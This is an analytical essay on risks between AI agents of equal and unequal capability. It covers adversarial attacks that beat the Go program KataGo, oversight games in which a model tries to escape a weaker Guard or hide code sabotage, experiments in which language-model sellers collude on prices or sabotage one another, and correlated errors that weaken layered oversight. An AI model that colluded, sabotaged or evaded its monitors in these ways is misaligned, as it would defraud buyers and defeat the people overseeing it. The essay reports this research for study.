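Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own extra training. The second was nine alternating rounds in which an adversary searched for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than the standard network does. Tseng and colleagues tried it because KataGo's developer suspected that the standard network judged large groups of stones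 from local patterns.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
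| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from repairing the damage. The other attacks vary the size and contents of the ring. These differences barely matter to a human defender, but programs that learned to handle one kind of ring didn't reliably handle another.

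The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 program won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. The elongated-ring attack won 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist a fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much. An attacker still needed far less computing power than was used to train the defended program, under 5% as much for the elongated ring and 26% for the ring with a small group inside.

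Newer networks may be more resistant to attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with standard ones and cut the known ring attack's success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and did not train a new adversary, the test that earlier defences failed. KataGo switched to a transformer design in mid-2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but reports no tests against adversaries.

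In ordinary play, KataGo remains well ahead of humans. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts this advantage at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin needed two stones to win by playing good Go, whereas an expert using the ring attack could give KataGo nine and still win. The comparison is rough because the two players faced different versions of the program.

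Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with a fighting game in which researchers took the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods and trained a program to beat it. Agents trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but the program eventually won more than half its games against each agent. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

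### Predicting oversight from a rating gap

If general capability predicted the outcome of a contest, developers could estimate in advance whether a weaker AI system could safely supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to model how general capability relates to success at oversight. They set up games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They matched every available Guard with every Houdini and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role.

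For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They describe the relationship between an agent's general capability and its rating in a game in three stages. Below some level of general capability, the agent can't play the game at all, and improvement makes no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. At a higher level, it plays as well as the game allows, and the rating stops rising. A counting game with a known optimal strategy showed all three stages.

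The slope of the middle stage determines how much a gap in general rating affects the game. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini with the same general rating would be evenly matched, and each gains half a point of game rating for every point of general rating. If the Guard's general rating is 400 points lower, its game rating is 200 points lower, and it should win about 24% of the time, compared with 9% if the full 400-point gap carried over.

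Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates when the final Houdini is 400 general points above the first Guard:

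| Game | Guard's task | Who gains more from general capability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the least impressive because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their sabotage worked. Greater general capability didn't make working sabotage more likely to fool the Guard.

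These rates are extrapolated from simple games and calculated as if the steps in the chain were independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive but didn't train them against particular Guards. In Go, training against a specific opponent turned a very weak player into one that beat a superhuman program. A Houdini that could practise against its Guard might therefore do much better than expected from its rating, though training could improve the Guard as well.

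### Testing language agents

The most direct way to compare language agents is to have every pair play each other in both roles and publish the full table of results. With nine models, this means 81 pairings, including games between copies of the same model. Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames per pairing. If a Guard wins 25 out of 50, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, or about 100 Elo points above or below even. Halving this uncertainty would take four times as many games.

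For bargaining, the table should record how much each side gained, because recording only who got the better deal would treat a one-dollar advantage the same as a ruinous one.

Tests should also use different kinds of opponents. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested language models on simple board games against opponents that moved at random, searched ahead or played perfectly. The strongest group of models played the counting game Nim optimally and tic-tac-toe almost optimally. In Connect Four, each model in that group failed to win any of its ten games against the opponent that searched ahead, even though that opponent played imperfectly.

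The evaluator can also score individual decisions, which can help separate poor choices from bad luck. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) does this for language agents in games with hidden information. Another approach is to let comparisons change with the situation. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) does this, and its measures include the largest advantage an opponent could gain, averaged over contexts.

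Matches within a pool can't establish how exploitable an agent is, because the opponent that would do the most damage may not be in the pool. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that finding an exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible moves, which is feasible only in small games. For large games such as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, they instead train an opponent to do as well as it can against a frozen copy of the agent. The amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

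A low estimate of an agent's exploitability can mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker wasn't good enough. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to beat an agent at Liar's Poker won about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent had probably improved, but the later versions may also have had weaknesses that these attackers couldn't find.

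The choice of attacker can greatly affect how exploitable an agent appears. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 of them, were mostly different for each defence. These attackers distorted what an agent observed instead of playing against it, but the strongest opponents probably also differ from agent to agent. Surviving an attack designed for another agent is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust.

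Since the worst case is usually unknowable, Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power an attacker needs to beat an agent, and how much extra thinking the agent needs to recover. A company could test a purchasing agent in a similar way by giving a team a fixed budget to train a seller against a frozen copy of the agent. If the best attack cost $50,000 to develop and gained $20 per deal, an attacker would need 2,500 deals to break even. But the same attack might work on other agents built on the same model, so the company would have to count their deals too.

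## Whether equal or unequal agents are more dangerous

Narrowing the capability gap between agents often reduces exploitation, because an agent has more to lose against a stronger opponent. But equal agents can fail in other ways. Evenly matched sellers might keep prices high together, and agents that think alike might all make the same mistake.

Models from two companies can be about equally capable but behave very differently. Most experiments with equal agents use copies of a single model, so their results may be due to the agents' similarity rather than their equal capability.

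### Collusion among equal and unequal sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still earned 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices, usually within five to seven rounds. This retaliation made the original price cut unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

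Economists usually expect collusion to be harder for unequal firms, because they have to coordinate on how to split the gain as well as on how high to set prices. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering one firm's production cost from 1 to as little as 0.25. At that cost, the firm would have had 72% of the market under competition, but the pair still got 71% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 85% when their costs were equal. Part of the drop came from how they shared the market, which left too many sales with the high-cost firm. However, both firms used the same algorithm, so they differed in cost but not in capability.

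Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, came closer to testing a capability gap. They had two sellers compete, using versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, both seeking long-run profit | 22% |
| A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 21% |
| One seeking long-run profit and one seeking immediate profit | 10% |
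| One that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |

The gap in model size barely lowered prices, though the unequal pair took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the copies. In one run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model held a fairly steady high price until the smaller one followed, then undercut it slightly to win more customers. Differences in goals, information and learning method disrupted collusion much more. The two models may not have differed greatly in pricing skill, so a wider gap could have a different effect.

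Inequality can also turn collusion into exploitation. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of learning algorithms, one program kept experimenting after its rival had settled on a strategy, and it profited from the rival's fixed behaviour.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the possible collusive gain, all-Gemini markets 72%, and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices high enough to drive customers away. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92%, more than either model did alone, but markets with one seller of each kind captured only 2%.

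Gemini always opened with the highest price, yet it earned less in mixed markets than Claude and DeepSeek, which followed at slightly lower prices. So the seller that leads a market to high prices may not gain the most from them. Lee chose models of similar size and cost, so the differences probably reflect disposition more than capability.

Copies of a capable model may collude even when they can't communicate directly. In August 2026, Anthropic described pricing games in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board of listings, so banning private messages would not have been enough to prevent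 collusion.

### High prices without collusion

Unequal sellers can also raise prices without cooperating. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

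Brown and MacKay's explanation is that a slow firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects a fast firm to respond quickly, because the cut will then gain it fewer customers. In a model fitted to the five retailers, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% compared with a market where all firms set prices simultaneously.

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay show that the effect can be much larger if the fast firm also commits to a pricing rule. For example, suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price.

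| Situation | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.0 | $32.0 |
| The fast firm reacts to the slow firm's price | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.1 | $33.2 |
| The fast firm also commits to a threat | $6.37 | $5.79 | $32.1 | $39.3 |
| Both collude fully | $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.0 | $36.0 |

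The fast firm charges $5.79 as long as the slow firm charges $6.37, and threatens to switch instantly to whatever price is best for itself if the slow firm charges anything else. The slow firm can't earn more than about $32.1 by deviating, so it might as well comply. The fast firm earns more than it would from full collusion, and Brown and MacKay show that customers can be worse off.

This example assumes an instant reaction and a fully binding rule, but it doesn't require the slow firm to plan ahead or agree to anything. An investigator looking for evidence of cooperation might therefore find none.

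Evidence from petrol stations suggests that equality and inequality can both harm buyers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two German stations competed locally, profit margins did not change when one adopted pricing software but rose 28% when both did. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a market in which a legal settlement cut off one petrol retailer's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened because the retailer could no longer react quickly and was in effect committed to its prices.

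Giving every seller equally fast software might not solve the problem. Brown and MacKay found that prices can stay high when all firms use pricing rules that respond to rivals' prices. Limiting how often anyone can change prices would remove the speed advantage but might not prevent collusion, since Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded while setting prices simultaneously.

### When agents all act alike

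Copies of a model can probably make the same choice without discussion, such as which side of the road to drive on, but their similarity is a disadvantage when they need to make different choices. In an experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, Anthropic told a group of agents to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked first.

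Similarity between agents can also hurt cooperation. In a repeated game with the same structure as the fishing example, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Unequal agents may divide work more easily because they are suited to different tasks. But they can misjudge their partners' abilities, as the chess engine Leela did when paired with Maia.

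### Correlated failure

Failures are correlated when agents tend to make the same mistakes on the same occasions. Suppose three agents check a contract and each misses an error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that always miss the same errors, all three miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third checks add nothing.

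Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the source of Reid and colleagues' 60% figure, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

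Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

An overseer can make some of the same mistakes as the agents it checks, even when it is more capable than they are. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model to mark weaker models' answers, it overestimated their accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

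Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much adding agents can help. They consider the part of each agent's behaviour that isn't a response to how far a price is from its true value. If this part has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

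Only the first term shrinks as N grows. If ρ is 0.5, averaging over ten agents reduces the variance by 45%, and averaging over a million reduces it by only 50%. Ross and colleagues found roughly this limit for seven language models. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. These results are only suggestive because the sample was so small.

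Acting alike can also be useful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated stock market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the stock's true value. The effect reversed when every model read commentary claiming that the official estimate of that value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only language models, all of them went wrong for the same reason, and the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

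Models from unrelated developers can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because most reasonable forecasters will get a surprising event wrong. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate a group's diversity. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents can also become more alike by interacting, and that the remedies it tested didn't prevent this.

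The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems is limited, so it isn't yet clear how much harm they cause in practice.

### Does equality prevent conflict?

Scholars of international relations disagree about a similar question, whether equally powerful states are less likely to fight. In the balance-of-power view, associated with Hans Morgenthau, equal states deter each other because neither can expect an easy victory. In the preponderance view, defended by Geoffrey Blainey and A. F. K. Organski, peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the weaker side won't risk a fight and the stronger can get what it wants without fighting.

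Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing time. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each agent loses the equivalent of 10 units in the fight.

| Stronger agent's chance of winning | It expects from fighting | The other agent expects from fighting | Peaceful splits that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal agents) | 40 | 40 | Either agent gets between 40 and 60 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | The stronger agent gets between 80 and 100 |

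The range of peaceful deals is 20 units wide in both cases, so the capability gap changes who gets what but not whether a peaceful deal exists. A fight becomes likely if the agents disagree about their chances. If each thinks it would win 70% of the time, each expects 60 from fighting, and no split of 100 gives both that much.

This favours the preponderance view if evenly matched contests are harder to predict. But that view also assumes that the weaker side will give way and the stronger side will then be satisfied. If the agents have 50 units each and one has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 30 more. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in a 1996 model that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether or not that division is equal.

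Historical evidence gives some support to preponderance. Stuart Bremer's 1992 study of wars between 1816 and 1965 found that two states were less likely to go to war if one was overwhelmingly stronger. But a weak state may avoid war by accepting terrible terms, as the weaker agent does in the 95/5 split.

Neither theory fits software agents well. Deterrence assumes that a fight would harm those who start it, but an agent's owner can restore it from a backup, and the owner bears most of the losses. Preponderance assumes that both sides can tell who is stronger, which is difficult when an agent meets an unfamiliar agent whose model, tools and computing budget are hidden. Agents may also have owners, marketplace operators or courts that can settle a dispute, whereas states have no reliable higher authority. The theories are probably most relevant on the open internet, where no one is in charge.

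Equality alone doesn't guarantee deterrence, since evenly matched Claude agents sabotaged one another when Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions. Both theories are harder to apply when relative strength is changing, which was Organski's main concern.

### How a stronger agent can help

An agent more capable than the others can sometimes provide a benefit that equal agents wouldn't. Suppose ten agents use a marketplace full of fake listings, and screening them out would be worth 3 to each agent. If screening takes effort worth 5, no agent will do it alone, even though the group would gain 30. If one agent is skilled enough to do it with effort worth 2, it will screen the listings for its own benefit, and the other nine will gain as well. Raising all ten agents to that level might work less well, because each could wait for another to do the screening.

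A strong agent can also lead, which makes coordination easier whether or not the coordination is desirable. Stronger models led when they opened the conversation in Davidson and colleagues' maze task. The larger model in Keppo and colleagues' experiment used the same ability to help sustain high prices.

A third role for a stronger agent is mediation. Two agents could each privately tell it the worst terms they would accept, and it could look for a deal neither had thought of. The mediator needs to be trustworthy as well as capable, because an agent that knows both sides' limits could easily exploit either side.

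### Drexler's case for many distinct systems

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler argues that people can use powerful AI more safely by dividing work among many distinct systems. He suggests having some systems propose plans and others look for flaws in them. The systems would have to collude to deceive the people in charge, and developers can make collusion difficult by training them differently, giving them separate tasks and restricting their communication and memory.

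The argument depends heavily on the systems deciding independently. Suppose each of ten systems has a 30% chance of exposing a dangerous plan. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all make the same decision, it is 70%.

Drexler's approach doesn't require the systems to be equally capable. A weaker system can still catch a stronger one's mistake if it has different weaknesses and the mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. The evidence on correlated errors challenges the approach more seriously than unequal capability does, since the most capable models seem to have the most similar weaknesses.

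The pricing experiments challenge Drexler's argument less than they might appear to, because their sellers meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices. Both conditions make collusion easier, and Drexler's approach tries to avoid them. But someone has to set up and maintain the restrictions that prevent them, so his argument is stronger for systems within one organisation than for agents that meet on the open internet.

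The table shows which mix of agents tends to make each kind of failure worse.

| Failure | When similar or equal agents are worse | When unequal or different agents are worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The agents need to make different choices but all make the same one | The agents follow different conventions or misjudge one another's abilities |
| **Conflict** | The contest is close and each side expects to win | The stronger side demands more than the weaker side will give up |
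| **Collusion** | The sellers share the same goals, information and methods | One seller leads and the others learn to follow |
| **High prices without collusion** | All sellers use rules that respond to one another's prices | One seller reacts faster and commits to a rule |
| **Exploitation** | One agent has a better role or bargaining position | One agent can predict or outplan another |
| **Correlated failure** | The agents are copies, or are highly capable models with similar blind spots | A stronger agent checks weaker ones that share its blind spots |

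## Capability gaps that change over time

The capability gap between two agents can change while they interact. One might move to a newer model, buy more computing power or learn from experience while the other stays the same. Risk frameworks mostly describe capability gaps, if they mention them at all, as though they were fixed. Hammond and colleagues touch on change when they warn that delegating decisions to AI agents could entrench existing inequalities, and when they mention in a footnote the hypothesis that Germany's worries about Russia's rising power contributed to the First World War. Reid and colleagues go further by describing a loop in which capable agents earn more and buy more computing power. Neither framework has a separate heading for changing gaps.

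Changes in capability gaps create three further problems. An agent that expects to become weaker may fight while it is still strong, an agent with an advantage may use it to gain a larger one, and a model update may change an agent suddenly.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. One of his two main explanations is a commitment problem, in which such a settlement exists but one side can't be trusted to honor it later.

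Suppose agents A and B compete for the same customers, whose business is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A would win a fight this year with probability 0.7, but B is about to upgrade, so A's chance next year will be 0.3. The winner of a fight this year gets both years' business, and a fight in either year costs each side 0.1. Suppose also that B can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand next year.

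If A fights this year, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and B can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If A waits, a fight next year would bring it only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so B will offer A no more than that next year. Even if B gives up all of this year's business, worth 1, A gets only 1.2 in total, so it does better by fighting now.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fights this year | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
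| A keeps the peace, and B gives up all of this year's business | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B also promises A 0.35 next year, and keeps the promise | 1.35 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

Both agents prefer the last row to a fight. But once B has upgraded, it has no reason to hand over 0.35 when A would settle for 0.2. A can foresee this, so it doesn't trust B's promise and fights. As Fearon points out, the declining side fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack.

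### How large the shift has to be

The outcome in this example depends on who makes the final demand. If A could make it, B would accept anything above the 0.6 it could get by fighting next year. A could then get up to 0.4 next year and 1.4 in total, more than it would get by fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which the two sides fight whoever makes the demands. It compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting now. Fighting is unavoidable if

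δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁),

where R₁ and R₂ are what the rising side could get by fighting now and in the next period, D₁ is what the declining side could get by fighting now, and V is the value of everything there is to divide. The discount factor δ is the weight the agents give to the next period, and it equals 1 in the example.

The surplus in the example is 2 − (0.5 + 1.3) = 0.2. B could get 0.5 by fighting now and 0.6 by fighting next year, a rise of only 0.1, so the condition isn't met and peace is possible if A bargains well. If the upgrade instead cut A's chance of winning to 0.1, B could get 0.8 by fighting next year, a rise of 0.3, which exceeds the surplus. B would then never leave A more than 0.2 next year, so A would fight now, because it could get at most 1.2 from peace and 1.3 from fighting.

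Powell also applies the condition to a version of Fearon's model that goes on indefinitely. If a fight destroys a tenth of everything at stake and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, they will fight when one side's chance of winning rises by more than about 11 percentage points. So when fighting destroys little, even a moderate upgrade could lead peaceful sides to fight.

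### Does this apply to AI agents?

The theory applies to more than war. Powell finds the same logic in models of coups, civil wars and officials who try to protect a policy from their successors. In each case, the parties can't commit to how they will divide future benefits, their relative power shifts, and either side can use its power now to lock in a share of those benefits, though doing so involves some loss.

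Locking in a share may be the hardest part for software agents, because a rival they shut out may return as soon as an administrator restores its access. Suppose a fight this year secures only this year's business. A can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from the fight and 0.2 next year, for a total of 0.8. A could get 1.2 from peace, so it has no reason to fight early.

Some commercial moves, however, have lasting effects. An agent might sign customers to multi-year exclusive contracts, start a price war to drive out a competitor, or persuade a marketplace to ban one. Preventive conflict between agents seems more likely to take these forms than to involve sabotage.

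Whether agents can make binding promises depends on where they meet. A marketplace or a court might enforce B's promise to pay 0.35, but there may be nobody able to enforce it on the open internet. Enforcement is also harder between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue for a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. That argument is about governments and doesn't require AI agents to fight.

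### Why more information may not help

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Russia's confidence made it unwilling to compromise. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's recent improvements, but Russia would have had little reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

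If two agents are about to fight because each overestimates its chances of winning, a trustworthy test of their abilities could prevent the fight. Such a test wouldn't help in the example with A and B, because both already know the numbers. It might make matters worse if A didn't already know about B's upgrade.

Powell makes a similar point about Britain before the Second World War. For much of the 1930s, Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims and made concessions it hoped would satisfy Germany. As it learned more, it became more confident that Germany wanted more than Britain was willing to concede, and war became more likely.

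The two causes can also occur together. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a conflict to prove it is stronger than others realise, and that a state that appears to be declining may fight to show it is still strong. An agent with a better model might have a similar reason to start a price war if it had no cheaper way to prove its ability.

### How the rising side can avoid a fight

B has the most to gain from finding a solution, since a fight leaves it with only 0.5. B could limit its upgrade so that A's chance next year is just over 0.4, which means A can expect slightly more than 0.3 next year. If B also gives up all of this year's business, A gets slightly more than 1.3 and prefers peace. B then gets almost 0.7, so it does better by becoming less capable than it could have been.

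States have done something similar. Fearon suggests this is one way to understand the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains as well. An AI agent's owner could delay an upgrade or give the other side access to the same model. But the other side would need a way to verify the delay, and software is easy to upgrade in secret.

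A could also solve the problem if it could make its own binding commitment to fight next year unless it received 0.35. B would agree, because it would get 0.65 by agreeing and 0.6 by fighting, and A would have no need to fight this year. As with Schelling's house buyer, giving up some freedom of action would strengthen A's position. But this wouldn't work after the larger upgrade, because B could then get 0.8 by fighting and would refuse to leave A 0.35.

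### When the prize is a source of strength

In the example, B's upgrade happens regardless of what the two agents agree to. But a concession can itself change the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War.

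Dividing computing power between AI agents can change the capability gap between them. If two agents are dividing 100 units of computing time, the one that gets 60 may also become the better negotiator when they next meet. The other agent may therefore refuse a split that it would accept if they were dividing money that couldn't be spent on computing.

Agents can divide computing time more finely than islands. Fearon finds that this kind of problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a sudden, large change in military strength. Two agents could transfer a few units at a time and adjust the terms as they went. The danger is greater with an indivisible prize, such as exclusive access to a model or data set.

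### When an advantage pays for a larger one

A capability gap can also widen without a fight if the stronger agent uses its gains to become more capable. Let g be the gap in points on some scale. A simple model of how it changes from one period to the next is

gₜ₊₁ = (1 + r − c) × gₜ,

where r is how much the stronger agent's extra earnings add to the gap, and c is how much of the gap the weaker agent closes by catching up. Both are fractions of the current gap. The gap grows if r is larger than c and closes if c is larger than r.

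Suppose each point of advantage earns the stronger agent an extra $50 per period, its owner spends 40% of this on improving the agent, and every $100 spent adds one point. Then r, the number of points added per period for each point of advantage, is 50 × 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.2. If the weaker agent closes a tenth of the gap each period, the gap grows by a net 10% per period, so a 10-point gap becomes 11, then 12.1, and about 26 after ten periods. If the weaker agent closes three-tenths, the gap shrinks by a net 10% per period, to 9, then 8.1, and about 3.5 after ten periods.

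Several things could keep r low. An agent's earnings normally belong to its principal, who may spend them on something else. More computing may also bring smaller and smaller improvements. If the stronger agent could gain at most 2 points per period from its spending, and the weaker one still closed a tenth of the gap, the gap would settle at 20 points, where the two effects cancel out.

How quickly the weaker agent can catch up depends on what it can buy or learn. A company whose agent has fallen behind may be able to switch to the same model as its rival, which could remove much of the gap at once. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that new developers had recently produced cheaper models that matched the best ones. Catching up is harder if the rival's advantage comes from private data, specialised software or a large computing budget.

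A weaker agent may also catch up more easily when the gap is small, since an agent that always loses learns little from competing. This could create a tipping point. Suppose r is 0.2, and the weaker agent closes 30% of any gap below 20 points but only 10% of a wider one. A gap of 15 points would then shrink and a gap of 25 would grow, even though the agents' owners behaved the same way in both cases.

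The bargaining experiments with language models don't show which case is typical. They measured how much agents gained from a capability gap, but the agents couldn't spend their earnings on better models or more computing power. A more informative experiment would let agents do this over many rounds and vary how easily the weaker ones could catch up. An agent that exists for only one task can't build on what it earns, but one that stays active for a long time can accumulate resources and information, which Reid and colleagues consider a risk factor in open environments.

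Compounding can also make the weaker agent less willing to trade. Suppose a deal would give the weaker agent 4 now but help its rival grow enough that the weaker agent loses 5 later. It would refuse, even though both sides would gain in the short run. The stronger agent could make the deal worthwhile by giving it an extra 2 up front, if its own gain were large enough. A promise to give the 2 later would raise the same commitment problem as before.

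### When a model is replaced

An agent's owner can replace its model overnight while keeping its name, accounts, contracts and reputation the same. The people and agents that deal with it may see no sign of the change.

An update can reverse which system has the advantage. In Go, extra training allowed KataGo to defeat the original adversary, until further training restored the adversary's advantage. At each stage, the results of earlier games would have been a poor predictor of later ones.

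A new model may also behave differently in ways that have little to do with capability. Affonso found that later OpenAI models cooperated less, so a business that had built a good relationship with an agent running on an early model might have found its successors much less cooperative.

Relying on experience with a particular counterpart is risky because the counterpart's model can change. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against opponents with too few tactics can become catastrophically overconfident. An agent that has dealt with the same counterpart a thousand times might be similarly overconfident after that counterpart's model changes. Because many agents run on the same few models, a single update could also change the capability gap between an agent and hundreds of its counterparts on the same day.

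Reputation systems may react too slowly when an agent's underlying model changes. They need agents to keep the same identity, but that can let a new model inherit trust that the old one earned. Recording the model version alongside each agent's history would help, and users could give recent behaviour more weight after a change.

A secret upgrade to one side's model creates private information, so the other side may misjudge its chances. Announcing the upgrade avoids this, but it can create a commitment problem by giving the other side a reason to act before the new model arrives. Advance notice is therefore safer with some protection, such as a contract that stays in force after the upgrade or a right for either side to withdraw.

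The timing of updates involves a similar trade-off. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to require the most important systems to update at the same time, or at different times. If two agents upgrade together and improve by the same amount, neither gains a temporary advantage. But if every agent in a market switches at once, a flaw in the new models could affect all of them before anyone notices. Hammond and colleagues also recommend introducing updates gradually, which limits the damage from such a flaw but leaves old and new versions interacting in the meantime.

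### What capability scores reveal about a changing gap

Benchmark scores and general capability indices can be used to track how far one model is ahead of another. The gap can be expressed in points or as a time lag, which is how long ago the leading model was at the other's current level. These two measures can give different impressions of the same gap.

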